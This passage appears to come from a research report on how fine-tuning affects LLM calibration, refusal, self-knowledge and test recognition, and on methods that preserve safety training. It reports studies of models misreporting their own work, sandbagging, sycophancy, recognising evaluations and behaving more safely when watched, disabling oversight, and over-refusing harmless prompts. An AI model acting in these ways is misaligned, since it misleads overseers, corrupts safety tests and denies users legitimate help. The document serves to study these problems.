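Fine-tuning changes the model. Suppose the threshold includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%, and the model gives four answers probabilities of 70%, 15%, 9% and 6%. The set contains the first two. After an update on another subject, the probabilities might be 88%, 7%, 3% and 2%. The model's first choice is the same, so its accuracy hasn't changed, but the set now contains only that answer. If the second answer was the right one, the set no longer includes it.

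Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, found this pattern in five models fine-tuned on sequences of tasks. In the most extreme case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Averaged over the models and seven sequences of classification or multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell 20.6 points and accuracy fell 5.4. In the sequence closest to the hospital's situation, which went from general questions to medical exam questions, Llama-3 8B lost 22 points of coverage and 3 of accuracy.

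Shihab and colleagues also compared possible causes of the lost coverage in one of the smaller models. Changes in the distribution of scores accounted for 89% of the variation in that loss, while changes in accuracy accounted for 18%. This fits the example above, in which the probabilities change but the first choice doesn't.

Some of the cases are less striking than they look. In one, a single unrelated update cut coverage on a language-inference task called MNLI from 87% to 34%, while accuracy changed by only two points. The model's accuracy had started at 30%, about what guessing would give, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. The Llama-3 8B results are more convincing.

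Ordinary retention methods didn't solve the problem. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them on a demanding mixture of tasks, where plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 8.3 points and coverage by 33.1. Replaying 5% of the old training data worked best on both measures. It cut the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have thought the problem nearly solved, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

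The repair they propose, calibration replay, leaves the weights alone. The developer keeps 200 labelled examples for each task and never trains on them. After every update, the new model scores these examples, and the developer recalculates the threshold for each task. On the same mixture of tasks, this reduced the loss of coverage to 1.8 points. A single threshold for all the tasks together left a loss of 5.6 points, because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average and can fall short on one task while exceeding the target on another. (One of the paper's tables also credits calibration replay with a much smaller accuracy loss than plain fine-tuning. A new threshold can't cause that, and another table shows the accuracy loss unchanged.)

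A new threshold restores coverage by letting more answers into the sets, so the repaired system may be less helpful. A set containing all four options always includes the right one, just as a model that declines everything never invents an answer. Shihab and colleagues report coverage but not set size, so it's unclear how much usefulness the system loses.

It also works only with a fixed list of possible answers and labelled examples. The hospital could use it to sort messages by urgency, but it gives no guarantee for a free-text reply about taking a drug during pregnancy. It corrects the threshold without changing what the model writes, so an assistant that has started to sound too sure will still sound too sure.

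### Why training makes models overconfident

Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, and later training tends to worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. Ordinary fine-tuning gives each training example one correct next word. The error keeps falling as the model's probability for that word approaches 100%, so training keeps raising the probability even after the model prefers the right word. This process doesn't check whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right on new questions.

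Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made several open models overconfident, whichever dataset it used. They also offer a possible explanation for poor calibration on unfamiliar questions. A mathematical upper limit on calibration error rises when a model's internal features overlap more, and earlier research had found that fine-tuning makes these features less diverse. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a higher limit allows a larger error without causing one.

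Their remedy, label smoothing, changes the target of training. Instead of aiming for 100% on the correct word and zero on everything else, training aims for

correct word: 1 − β + β/K
every other word: β/K

where K is the number of possible words and β sets the amount of smoothing. With β at 0.1 and only four possible words, the targets would be 92.5% and 2.5%. Training now penalises a model for being more certain than that.

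On MMLU, smoothing cut the ECE of a 7B Mistral model from 9.6 points to 2.8 and of an 8B Llama 3 model from 5.0 to 1.2. Accuracy changed by half a point or less. The training data also affected ECE. Without smoothing, the same Mistral model had an ECE of 13.4 points after training on one dataset and 7.1 after another.

Smoothing helped Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights much less. Huang and colleagues show that small models with large vocabularies can't easily concentrate their probability on one word, so they have less overconfidence to correct. The tests measured the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so they don't show whether a smoothed model is more likely to write "I'm not sure". Other changes to training, such as self-distillation and adaptive learning rates, may also protect calibration, but smoothing targets overconfidence directly.

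Conversation can also distort a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work showing that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Training on human approval can also make models more sycophantic, so that they adjust their confidence to suit the user's beliefs.

The way developers score models makes all this worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam that gives no credit for a blank answer. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Guessing can never lower its score. If a wrong answer cost three points instead, the same guess would earn

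0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

on average, and a model would do better to admit ignorance whenever it was less than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because adding a few new honesty tests would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else.

The same incentive applies when a small update is tested with an exam like the hospital's, and it can make a repair appear to do more damage than it does. Some of the accuracy the model lost on HotpotQA after RAIT may have come from lucky guesses, which the model replaced with "I don't know".

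Developers could notice the damage if they measured it, but they rarely publish such measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration, not a full survey. Adding the results would usually take little extra work, since the benchmarks already record whether each answer is right and developers would only need to add a confidence score for each one.

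### Declining because the grounds are missing

A model may decline to answer because the request is harmful or because it has no good basis for an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the first compliance refusal and the second epistemic refusal. If a visitor asks the hospital's assistant which overdose would look like a natural death, it should decline however much it knows. If a nurse uploads two protocols that give different doses and asks which dose is correct, the request is harmless, but the assistant should point out the contradiction instead of choosing one.

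*RefusalBench* tests epistemic refusal in models that answer from documents supplied with the question. The researchers took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or the documents to create six kinds of problem: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion where the documents contain only facts. Each problem came in three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer at the lowest strength, so the test also detects needless refusals.

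No model did well at both answering and declining. With one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly declined 73.0% of the questions it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the highest score of any model was 47.4%. A refusal had to identify the right kind of problem to count as correct, so a model that rightly declined but gave the wrong reason was marked wrong. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the one-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

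Larger models and longer reasoning don't reliably improve epistemic refusal. Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17% refusal accuracy at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and giving Claude 4 Sonnet more room to reason raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point. Training on pairs of better and worse answers helped much more, giving an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights 3.4 times the refusal accuracy it had after learning only from example answers. A developer can therefore teach epistemic refusal, but the training examples have to include this kind of problem, because replaying refusals of weapon requests wouldn't teach a model to notice that two protocols disagree.

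Tests can also confuse the two kinds of refusal. Liu and colleagues detected "I don't know" responses by looking for words of abstention, apology or denial, which also appear in "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." An update that made a model refuse more requests of every kind could therefore raise its score for declining unanswerable questions without making it more honest.

### Reports on the model's own work

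All of these experiments concern facts or documents. The faults that OpenAI reported in GPT-6.1 Astra included false accounts of the model's own actions, and there seems to be no published test of whether ordinary fine-tuning damages honesty about actions in the same way. An agent that claims to have run tests it never ran often has the record of its actions in the conversation, and its false claim doesn't reflect a gap in its knowledge of the world.

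*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) comes closer to the question. It tested for strategic deception, evasion, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance after fine-tuning on ordinary data with some misaligned examples mixed in. When these made up 1% of the data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than a control version's. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 8%. The two Qwen figures imply that the control version was somewhat more honest than the original, so the misaligned examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, seem to have caused the harm there. On HotpotQA, by contrast, ordinary questions and answers were enough to make a model invent facts. But the honesty score doesn't separate false reports about completed work from other kinds of dishonesty, and a single comparison is weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves honesty about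 such work intact.

There is some evidence that training a model to be candid about facts can make it more candid about its own conduct. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors they had just made. The models then became more likely, when questioned, to confess to hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even if their instructions pressed them to conceal these. This does not show whether a model that loses one kind of honesty also loses the other. Testing that would require comparing an agent's reports with its action logs before and after a harmless update.

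## Self-knowledge and awareness of oversight

A model can report its own faults reliably only if it has accurate information about itself. This includes information about what it is, such as who developed it and that it has no body, and about how it tends to behave, such as that it often gives in when a user insists. Oversight awareness instead concerns the model's current situation, such as whether it is being tested.

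An update can change one of these without the others. After learning new guidelines, the hospital's assistant might still know that it is an AI system with no access to charts. It might also give in to senior doctors more often than before without knowing it, and it might have become better at telling the hospital's test questions from a nurse's real ones.

### Knowing what it is

Laine and colleagues released the first broad test of this content, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset covers several kinds of self-knowledge and includes a section on recognising tests. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, reuses some of the dataset's tasks, including one in which a model must say whether thoughtful replies or charm and beauty would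 be a more practical way for it to persuade someone.

A good score on such tasks is hard to interpret. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises this doubt and rates the overall evidence on situational awareness as conflicted. A model may also score well because it has memorised a public benchmark or learned stock phrases about being an AI.

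*AwarenessBench* has a further problem with "self-image", which it tests by asking questions such as the model's favourite ice cream ten times. The score for each question is

Σ pₘ²

where pₘ is the share of the ten replies that give answer m. Seven replies of "vanilla" and three of "chocolate" score 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. Ten replies of "vanilla" score 1, although the model has never eaten any. The score rewards a consistent self-description whether or not it is true.

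Consistency is still worth checking after an update, because bad fine-tuning can reduce it. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied models with emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. Each original model's replies fell into one or two groups of similar statements. Most of the misaligned models gave replies that fell into dozens of groups, and they named the right developer less often.

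The researchers also showed each model two summaries of a news article, one it had written and one by Claude, and asked which was its own. After the harmful training, nearly all the models scored close to 50%, about what they would get by guessing. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code did worse on this task even though it could still say who it was, so asking a model its name is too weak a test. Researchers disagree about whether recognising one's own writing counts as self-knowledge, since a model might do it just by being familiar with a style.

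### Knowing how it behaves

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe habits they had learned through fine-tuning, even though nobody had described those habits to them. The training data contained only examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code or making risky choices, and the prompt contained no examples. This suggested a simple safety check, in which a developer asks the updated model what has changed.

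In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in other conversations. They then fine-tuned the models on the correct answers, which partly reversed this. After each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Across 15 versions, including some trained on code, self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness (a rank correlation of 0.79).

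The results for the repaired models are less encouraging. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after repair, while their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the self-ratings recovered much further than behavior did. This gap came from the two smaller models. A developer who relied on their self-ratings would have thought the repair had worked better than it had.

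A simpler explanation for some of the result is that a model trained to give wrong answers might call itself harmful because that was also a wrong answer before this training. The models trained on insecure code are evidence against this explanation, since they also rated themselves more harmful after training, though by a smaller amount.

A description can also be true of a model without being specific to it. For example, "I sometimes give in when users push back" fits almost every chat model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed their experiments to separate such general descriptions from ones specific to a model. They ran nine tests of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, on nine models, three of which they also tested with reasoning turned on.

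Each test has many conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each condition and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions followed the actual rates perfectly, and 0 would mean they gave no indication of which conditions were worse.

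They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". For another comparison, they averaged the other models' predictions about themselves and used the result to predict the target model's behaviour. If a model has private information about itself, its own answers should predict its behaviour better than this average does.

| Information given | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
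|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models' answers about themselves were the worst predictor of their behaviour in both rows. Showing the models the exact questions helped, but even then their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well as their answers about themselves. The average of the other models' actual behaviour, with a correlation of 0.53, was a better predictor than any of the answers.

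The last column has an unfair advantage because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. In a comparison that avoids this, Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's answers against its own behaviour and, separately, against that of each other model. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, so the answers fitted other models almost as well as the one that gave them.

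This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to a model:

1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the variation is specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for a test of exam performance, where all the models found the same subjects hard. It reached about 97% in tests of whether agents follow a company's policy. There was plenty for a model to know about itself there, and self-reports still had correlations below 0.1. (Predicting a long interaction from its first message is also difficult, so ignorance of itself may not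 be the only reason.)

Given the exact questions, the models' answers about themselves added a little information beyond the other models' average behaviour. The clearest effect of asking about "you", however, was self-flattery. Where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than those of smaller models, though the margin of error does not rule out a modest improvement.

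### Teaching a model to predict itself

A developer could try to supply this knowledge to models that lack it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. All four became better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but little of this improvement carried over to other kinds.

Part of the problem is that the training changed the behaviour it taught the models to describe. Gemma's tendency to agree with statements shifted by 0.05 and Llama's by 0.27, so Llama partly learned to describe its behaviour from before the training. The training also made some behaviour more typical and therefore easier to predict. On a test of discrimination, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22, but predictions from the other models' average, which don't use those reports, improved by 0.13, so only the difference of 0.09 suggests that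 Llama learned something about itself.

A second kind of training followed earlier work by Binder and colleagues, who taught models to predict a property of their own answer to a single prompt. It raised Llama's accuracy at these predictions from 45.8% to 73.6% on new categories of behaviour. But Llama's reports of how often it behaved in a certain way hardly improved, with the average correlation moving from 0.18 to 0.19.

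Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. A rate across hundreds of situations doesn't appear in the activations for any one of them. The model can memorise such a rate, but what it memorises covers only the situations in the training data.

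An update can therefore make a model's self-knowledge false without erasing it. The hospital's assistant might have learned that it gives in to pressure in 5% of cases. If an update raises the rate to 20%, a method that preserves the old statement will leave the assistant with the wrong figure.

### Recognising a test

Models seem to have better information about whether they are being tested than about how they usually behave. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for information about being tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Each pair differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions and used the resulting direction as a probe.

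They then applied the probe to real users' conversations and to questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Its AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, where 0.5 is chance, but below 0.5 at some layers of the Olmo models.

The researchers used the released copies of Olmo from each stage of training to see when the information appeared. The probe already worked on the pretrained models, improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same through later stages. The direction also changed during supervised fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, while between the later stages it was at least 0.998. Reblitz-Richardson found much the same pattern for moral distinctions in the same family of models.

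*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also found that instruction tuning mattered more than size for recognizing tests. When 37 open models classified transcripts as tests or real use, 24 did better than chance. The best reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Within a family, instruction tuning raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07. Developers may therefore make a model better at recognizing tests through ordinary fine-tuning without meaning to.

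Some of this apparent recognition is only sensitivity to format, since benchmark questions tend to look like exam questions. Nayan and colleagues used a set of prompts in which tests could look casual and real requests could look like benchmarks. A Gemma model's AUC at telling the two apart fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and a Llama model's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, because both had largely been classifying by appearance. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from paired prompts with matching styles, which helps, but their test prompts still differed in topic, style and length.

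### Inside, in words and in conduct

An evaluator without access to a model's activations has to rely on what the model writes. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of every model's responses showed none. The probe's scores for how test-like the prompts were were also only weakly related to whether models mentioned a test. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model, about what a random direction in the activations would give.

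That weak agreement may partly reflect a poor measure of stated awareness. The judge originally scored responses from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and found some awareness in 3–6% of the fine-tuned Olmo models' responses. When the researchers had the same responses scored from 0 to 100, 57–67% scored above zero. The correlation with the probe was low on both scales, but the gap between the results is a reason not to put much trust in a single percentage for how often a model notices tests.

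Studies disagree about whether models behave differently when they say they are being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues cite one study of open reasoning models which found that this stated awareness had little effect on behaviour, and another which found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, or secret violations of their rules, when their reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Some of the improvement after training against covert actions may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

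*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training, may make models behave more safely on tests even when they don't mention being tested. The paper itself contributes a model trained to mark prompts it judges to be tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning, so researchers can try their detection methods on known cases.

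Nayan and colleagues varied what 35 models were told about the same harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Extra caution in a test therefore isn't always a response to being watched. Any mention of consequences may make models more careful.

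### Which part is worth keeping

One reason to keep oversight awareness is that a model can defer to its overseers only if it knows that they exist, what they have authorised and how to reach them. The hospital's assistant can pass a doubtful prescription to a pharmacist only if it knows that a pharmacist reviews its work. If the assistant could also describe its own habits accurately, the hospital could focus its checks where the assistant tends to fail.

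The case against concerns the tests. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test prompts and mistakes a share f of real conversations for tests. It gives harmful answers at a rate s when it takes the conversation for a test and at a higher rate u when it doesn't. The test then understates the real rate by

(q − f) × (u − s)

If u is 10%, s is 2%, q is 60% and f is zero, the test shows 5.2% harmful answers while real users get 10%. If q was only 20% before an update, the test would have shown 8.4% then, so the update would appear to have made the model safer even though its behavior with real users hadn't changed. These numbers are invented, but supervised fine-tuning did strengthen the internal signal in Olmo, so a developer can't assume that q stays fixed.

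Existing safety tests may also be easy for models to recognize. Nguyen and colleagues applied a probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception, and it classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. According to a 2026 Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

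In the formula, the error comes from information that distinguishes one conversation from another. "Staff may review anything I write" is equally true in a test and on the ward, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. If a model treated every conversation as open to review, q and f would be equal and the error would disappear. So the model should keep facts like this, which hold in every conversation, along with its identity, its limits and its permissions. The ability to guess from a prompt's style that a conversation is a test can be both useful and harmful.

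Even that ability has legitimate uses. An agent should know whether a command will delete a practice file or a patient's record. But the developer can state this in the instructions, which is safer than leaving the agent to infer it from how realistic the file looks.

Training models to stop mentioning tests could remove the mentions while leaving the recognition in place. The outside evaluator knew that its results were unreliable because the model's output mentioned the test. A better response is to leave test recognition out of the content that a retention method protects, measure it before and after each update, and make the tests more like real use. A combined score such as the one in *AwarenessBench* would work against this, because it counts both self-knowledge and test recognition, and a developer who tried to preserve the total would be protecting both.

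### What retention methods do about it

No published retention method seems to explicitly target self-knowledge or measure whether it survives. Despite its title, *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use a model's own knowledge to protect its abilities. The old model writes practice questions and answers, which the developer mixes into the new training. The experiments measure accuracy on earlier tasks, not what the model knows about itself.

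The closest evidence of protection comes from Tagade and colleagues, who trained models on 2,000 examples of picking out their own summaries before exposing them to harmful data. In GPT-4.1, this reduced all four measures of later misalignment, including willingness to disable oversight and to frame a colleague. Training on correct medical or financial advice, or on general knowledge, improved some measures and worsened others. In the other two models, self-recognition training was the most consistent defence, though not always the strongest. Training with randomly assigned labels, which taught the models to be wrong about their own writing half the time, worsened later misalignment.

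These experiments used self-recognition to prevent misalignment, and they don't show that the models came to understand their own behaviour more accurately. The training data was also deliberately harmful, so the benefit for an ordinary update is unknown. Removing the system prompt that told a model who it was substantially reduced emergent misalignment, which complicates the idea of strengthening a model's identity. Tagade and colleagues conclude that a well-defined character can be a target for harmful training, and that developers should reinforce the character as well as specify it.

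An update may make a model's self-description false, so it may be better to produce a new one each time. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model, each with a known habit, and then trained a single LoRA add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own habit. A developer can attach the same add-on to a newly updated model and ask what has changed.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the same task as describing τ in

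θ = θ₀ + τ

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ is the updated set and τ is everything the update changed. The description can be wrong. Earlier researchers added a second round of training, on pairs of better and worse descriptions, because the adapted models sometimes invented habits they didn't have. A hospital that used such a tool would still need to measure the assistant's behaviour, but the description could suggest which behaviours to measure first.

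## Retention methods that work from safety examples

Developers have many more ways to protect refusal than self-knowledge, partly because refusal is easy to show in examples. A dataset of a few hundred harmful prompts, each with a good refusal, defines what later training should keep. Some retention methods mix these examples into the new training data, and others use them to decide which weight changes to restrict. Both kinds of method target only what the examples contain, so they preserve other behavior only incidentally.

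### Storing answers or storing scores

The simplest of these methods is replay. Suppose the hospital keeps a buffer of 500 examples from its assistant's safety training. When it fine-tunes the assistant on 5,000 questions about the new guidelines, it shuffles in the 500 old examples, so one training example in eleven is old.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* puts replay and two related methods into one formula:

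L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α · MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ)

L is the total error that training minimizes. X and Y are the prompts and answers of the new task, and Xᵣ and Yᵣ are those in the buffer. f gives the model's output scores, one for every word fragment in its vocabulary at each point in the answer. CE (cross-entropy) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next fragment. Zᵣ contains the earlier model's scores on the buffer examples, and MSE is the average squared difference between those scores and the current model's. β and α weight the last two terms.

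Setting β to 1 and α to 0 gives ordinary replay, where the buffer holds prompts and answers. Setting β to 0 and α to 1 gives dark experience replay (DER), a form of logit distillation, where the buffer also holds the earlier model's scores. These take up much more space than text because every position in an answer has a score for each fragment in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 fragments, a 100-fragment answer has 3.2 million scores. Setting both α and β to 1 gives DER++.

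Replaying stored refusals with the cross-entropy term can make the model more cautious than the earlier model, while the distillation term restores the earlier model's behaviour. Suppose the earlier model gave the first word of a stored refusal a probability of 60%, and fine-tuning on guidelines has cut this to 30%. Both terms push the probability back up. The distillation term stops at 60%, where the old and new scores match, but the cross-entropy term keeps pushing towards 100%, because −log p reaches zero only there.

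### Using the examples to restrict updates

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) keeps the same kind of buffer but doesn't train on it directly. At each step it computes two gradients, g for the new task and s for the stored examples. A training step moves the weights against g, so if g and s point in broadly opposite directions, a step that helps the task will raise the error on the stored examples. A-GEM then replaces g with

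g′ = g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

Here g·s is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖s‖ is the length of s. The subtraction removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the stored examples. The remaining gradient is at right angles to s, so a small step along it leaves the average error on those examples unchanged. A larger step may change that error, because the gradients change as the weights move.

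Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the examples once, before the new training starts, to measure how much each weight matters to safety. It then minimises

L = CE(task) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ,safe is its value after safety training, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, the developer takes the derivative of the log-probability of each stored answer with respect to that weight, squares it and averages over the examples. If one weight has an Fᵢ of 9 and another has an Fᵢ of 1, moving the first costs nine times as much as moving the second by the same amount. After the measurement the developer can throw the examples away and keep only two numbers per weight.

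Model merging needs no examples during the new training either, because its memory consists of saved models. MagMax, the version that Alssum and colleagues tested, compares the weights after each stage of training with the original pretrained weights:

Δₜ = θₜ − θ₀

For each weight, merging takes the largest change from the pretrained value, in either direction, multiplies it by a scaling factor and adds it to that value. Suppose safety training raised a weight by 0.05 and fine-tuning then lowered it by 0.04, leaving a total change of 0.01. Merging keeps the 0.05 and so undoes the fine-tuning for that weight. If fine-tuning had lowered the weight by 0.12, the total change would be −0.07, and merging would keep that instead. This method relies on bigger changes mattering more, which isn't obviously true of safety.

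### How well they keep refusal

To compare these methods, Alssum and colleagues first gave pretrained models safety training on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half were harmful prompts with detailed refusals, and half were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the models on one of three tasks: school mathematics, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, or writing Python code. The methods that replay safety examples during fine-tuning had 250 for mathematics or reviews and 500 for code, equal to 5% of the task data.

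The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7B when the task data contained nothing harmful. Attack success is an average over three sets of harmful prompts, with another model as the judge. Refresh Learning is a variant of replay that adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: task score | Reviews: attack success | Reviews: task score | Code: attack success | Code: task score |
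|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The three methods with access to stored examples throughout fine-tuning did best. EWC left attack success at 44.8% after the mathematics training and lost more than half of the task score on code. A plausible reason is that EWC estimates the importance of each weight separately, at its starting value. Small changes to many weights that look unimportant individually could still add up to a change in behaviour.

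The methods also differed when the customer's data included harmful examples. The researchers replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful prompts and harmful answers, which raised attack success after ordinary fine-tuning to between 77% and 87%. With DER, it stayed between 1.7% and 5.9%. With A-GEM, it reached 16.6% on mathematics and 15.0% on reviews. A-GEM's projection must handle two directly conflicting gradients, since one teaches the model to comply with harmful requests and the other to refuse them. SafeInstr, an earlier method that mixes safety examples into the task data much as ordinary replay does, had rates of 5.8% to 7.2%, so the scores DER stores seem to have helped a little.

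DER leads to more over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning. In the runs with harmful data, models trained with DER declined 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. That 1% isn't a sensible target, because ordinary fine-tuning makes the model comply with almost everything. Still, a customer who asks the model legitimate questions about poisons or weapons would notice the difference.

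DER did so well here partly because the model whose scores it stored had just learned to refuse prompts from the same dataset as the buffer, so restoring that model's behaviour restored safe behaviour. A developer who starts from a released chat model with weaker safety training would also copy that model's weaknesses.

### Copying refusals and copying the earlier model

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, from October 2026, tests the effect of each of the two signals in the replay formula separately. It fine-tunes released chat models, mainly Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each model learns each task from 5,000 examples, through a new LoRA update added to the earlier ones.

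The buffer holds 500 examples, again from WildJailbreak. Of these, 350 pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, and 150 pair a harmless but suspicious-looking prompt with a helpful answer. The researchers kept only prompts that the original model already handled correctly. But the answers come from the dataset, so the model learns refusals it did not write. For the distillation term, the researchers recorded the original model's scores on these answers.

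They measured attack success on 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They measured over-refusal on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and 500 harder ones from OR-Bench-hard. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
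| | No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Stored scores (DER) | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Both (DER++) | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Stored answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | Stored scores (DER) | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Both (DER++) | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

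Compared with the original Mistral model, training on stored answers cut attack success by 51.1 percentage points and raised over-refusal on the harder prompts by 53.4. Distillation, which matches the stored scores, cut attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. This difference is to be expected, because distillation kept the model close to the original, which already complied with about half of the harmful requests. Training on stored answers moved the model much further towards refusing anything that looked risky.

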